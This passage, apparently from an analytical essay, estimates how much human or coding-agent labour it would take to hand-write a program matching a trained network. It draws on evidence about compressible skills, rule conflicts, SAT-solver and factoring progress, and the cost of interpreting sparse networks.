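At Carlsmith's middle estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOPs per second for the brain, the 800,000 person-years of thinking come to 5.8 × 10²⁷ FLOPs, about six times the compute used to train GPT-6 Astra. Contrary to the objector's claim, deliberate design would therefore take more steps than training, unless the brain does less computation than this estimate or the designers can leave out most of what the network stores.

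### Trivia, skills and interacting rules

Designers could probably leave out much of what a network stores. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, distinguishes facts from skills such as reasoning and following instructions. A network has to store the year a particular student contest began, because nobody can work it out from general knowledge. That takes about nine bits if the year could be any between 1500 and 2025. Skills can fit into less space as training methods improve, and Li cites claims that a 2026 model with seven billion weights matches a 2023 model with 70 billion on common tests.

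Li checked this with 1,400 questions about facts, some as obscure as the research field of a rarely cited computer scientist. Across 100 models with published weights, newer models scored no higher than older ones of the same size. The number of weights was the best predictor of a model's score.

If someone wanted only the skills, and seven billion weights could hold them, programmers would have to write 14 billion bits. That would take 5,600 person-years by the earlier calculation, less than three times Cyc's total. They could copy many of the facts from existing databases. But no database lists most of what people know about muddy tires, so Cyc's staff had to write such things down. A skill that training can compress into a few billion weights may also take far more space as readable code.

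The estimate could also be much too low, because it allows no time for resolving conflicts between rules. At 100 bits per rule, two trillion bits make 20 billion rules, which form 2 × 10²⁰ pairs. Cyc provides a rough upper limit on how common conflicts are. Its 30 million entries form 450 trillion pairs, and its staff spent four million hours on the whole project. Even if they had spent all that time resolving conflicts, at an hour each, they could have resolved only about one for every 100 million pairs.

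At that rate, 20 billion rules would take about a billion person-years to reconcile. The true rate may be far lower, and designers can keep most rules apart by dividing a program into modules. The work grows in proportion to the number of rules if each rule can affect only a fixed number of others, but with the square of the number of rules if any rule can affect any other. Quadratic growth is slower than exponential growth, but it would still be enough to rule out the project.

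### The same job for coding agents

Coding agents write much faster than people. Suppose an agent writes 50 tokens a second, day and night, and one token in 100 ends up in the finished program. At ten bits per token, the agent would add 432,000 bits a day, as much as 43 programmers. Writing two trillion bits would take 4.6 million agent-days, or less than five days for a million agents.

Agents on that scale may be possible. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports Epoch AI's estimate that nearly two billion agents could soon exist if they ran on cheap models, though this is an upper bound. Stewart also reports that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than prices did for any earlier transformative technology.

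The falling-film controller described earlier gives a rough price. Codex wrote 74,000 tokens for $13.95, including the cost of what it read. If one token in 100 survives, that $13.95 buys 7,400 bits, so two trillion bits would cost about $3.8 billion. The human programmers would cost 21 times as much.

The computation is about 2% of what was used to train GPT-6 Astra. Writing 20 trillion tokens, at 200 billion operations each, takes 4 × 10²⁴ FLOPs. Codex also read about three new tokens for every one it wrote, which raises the total to 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOPs.

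Writing is therefore unlikely to be the bottleneck for agents. They would also have to test what they wrote, and on Craftax they wrote 11.8 million tokens to improve one program for one game. More importantly, both this calculation and the one for human programmers assume that the writer already knows what to write. When an agent can already state something in words, it is closer to translating than designing, and the total should include the agent's own training.

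### Progress without networks

Hand design might also get faster with practice. Grace (2013) collected evidence in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* on how quickly people improve algorithms, mostly in fields where they were not training networks. In most of these fields, better algorithms contributed 50–100% as much progress as better hardware. The algorithmic progress was usually fairly smooth and came in small steps.

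One of the fields was Boolean satisfiability, or SAT. Solving a SAT problem means finding out whether a set of variables, each either true or false, can meet a list of conditions. Engineers use SAT solvers to check circuit designs, among other things. With 100 variables there are about 10³⁰ combinations, but a solver doesn't have to try them one by one. Suppose the conditions include "if A and B are true, then C is true" and "if A and B are true, then C is false". A solver that sets both A and B to true runs into the contradiction and records a new rule that they can't both be true, which eliminates a quarter of all combinations.

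In competitions between 2007 and 2011, SAT solvers improved by 5–15% a year, depending on the type of problem. Some programs for mixed integer programming, which covers tasks such as planning production in whole units, roughly doubled in speed every year. Grace warns that people drew attention to this example because its progress was so fast. Results from competitions announced in advance are better evidence than examples picked afterwards.

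Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020) measured two decades of progress more directly in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*. They ran old and new solvers on a computer from 1999 and another from 2019, giving each solver 15 minutes for each of 200 problems. The table gives the range in the number of problems solved by three solvers of each generation, with the number solved by at least one of the three in brackets.

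| Solvers | Solved on the 1999 computer | Solved on the 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
| From 1996 to 2003 | 37–73 (87) | 71–93 (124) |
| From 2016 to 2019 | 77–106 (124) | 188–195 (198) |

New solvers on the old computer did slightly better than old solvers on the new one, and the two groups tied when the researchers pooled each group's results. So 20 years of work on algorithms was worth at least as much as 20 years of better hardware. The problem set may favour the new solvers, since people had widely used it for tuning, but developers had designed those solvers for modern machines. The winner of a 2019 competition solved only 77 problems on the old computer, fewer than either of the other new solvers.

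In *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, Sherry and Thompson (2021) surveyed 113 families of algorithms and found that about half had improved little or not at all, while 14% had improved enough to transform how people could use them.

If designers' productivity improved at the rates Grace found and the labour needed for training did not fall, the 160-fold handicap in labour would disappear after the times below.

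| Yearly improvement | Improvement over 20 years | Time to improve 160-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.7 times | 104 years |
| 15% | 16 times | 36 years |
| 100% | about a million times | 7 years |

These rates are for improvements in running speed, not in the labour of writing programs, so the table only shows how much the estimate depends on the rate. Grace also had little information about how many people worked on each problem. A field that improves by 15% a year with 100 researchers might improve much faster with 10,000, or hardly any faster.

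SAT researchers also had an advantage over people building vision systems by hand, because they could state each problem exactly and check a proposed solution quickly. In several areas of machine learning, including translation and speech recognition, Grace found that gains in percentage accuracy had slowed sharply by 2013. Part of that slowdown comes from the choice of measure, because a percentage point can be worth more at 90% accuracy than at 30%.

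### How a large multiple becomes exponential

The figure of 800,000 person-years assumes that designers can state every rule. If they could state all but one in 1,000 of the 20 billion rules, 20 million would be missing. If each missing rule took someone half a year to discover, finding them all would take ten million person-years, more than 12 times the labour of writing the rules. The total would still be a fixed multiple.

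The slowdown from hand design stops being a fixed multiple if a missing feature is useless until other missing features are in place. Suppose each feature has 1,000 candidates and each test takes an hour.

| Features that must be right together | Tests | Labour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | half a person-year |
| 2 | 1 million | 500 person-years |
| 3 | 1 billion | 500,000 person-years |
| 4 | 1 trillion | 500 million person-years |

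One group of three such features could take more than half as much labour as writing the entire program. Faster testing would change this limit only a little, as in the earlier example of a recogniser with many parts.

Understanding a problem better can sometimes remove this kind of growth. The simplest way to factor a number is trial division, which tries every divisor up to the number's square root and takes ten times as much work for every two extra digits. Grace reports that computing power grew about 10,000-fold over two decades, enough to add eight digits by this method. Over the same period, the largest number anyone had factored grew by about 110 digits. This comparison overstates what new ideas contributed in those years, because people were already using better methods at the start and spent more on the largest attempts. But no realistic budget would have been enough to factor such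 large numbers by trial division.

Milder assumptions can also lead to exponential growth. Stockfish's developers needed about 26,000 games to detect a gain of 3.4 Elo points, and halving the gain quadruples the number of games needed. If one feature gained a program 3.4 points and each later feature gained half as much as the one before, the tenth after it would take about 27 billion games to detect. Designers can often avoid this by testing a feature only in the cases where it matters, as Gallego's agents did with separate levels and goals in Craftax, but they first have to know which cases those are.

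A trained network can supply features that nobody could name, but researchers then have to interpret them. Gao and colleagues needed about a researcher-day to understand each small circuit in their sparse transformers, one of which had nine connections. If someone could train a sparse network with a trillion weights, with one in 1,000 nonzero, it would have a billion connections. If each researcher interpreted ten connections a day, the whole network would take 400,000 person-years, about half the estimate for writing a program by hand. It would take longer if most circuits are more complex.
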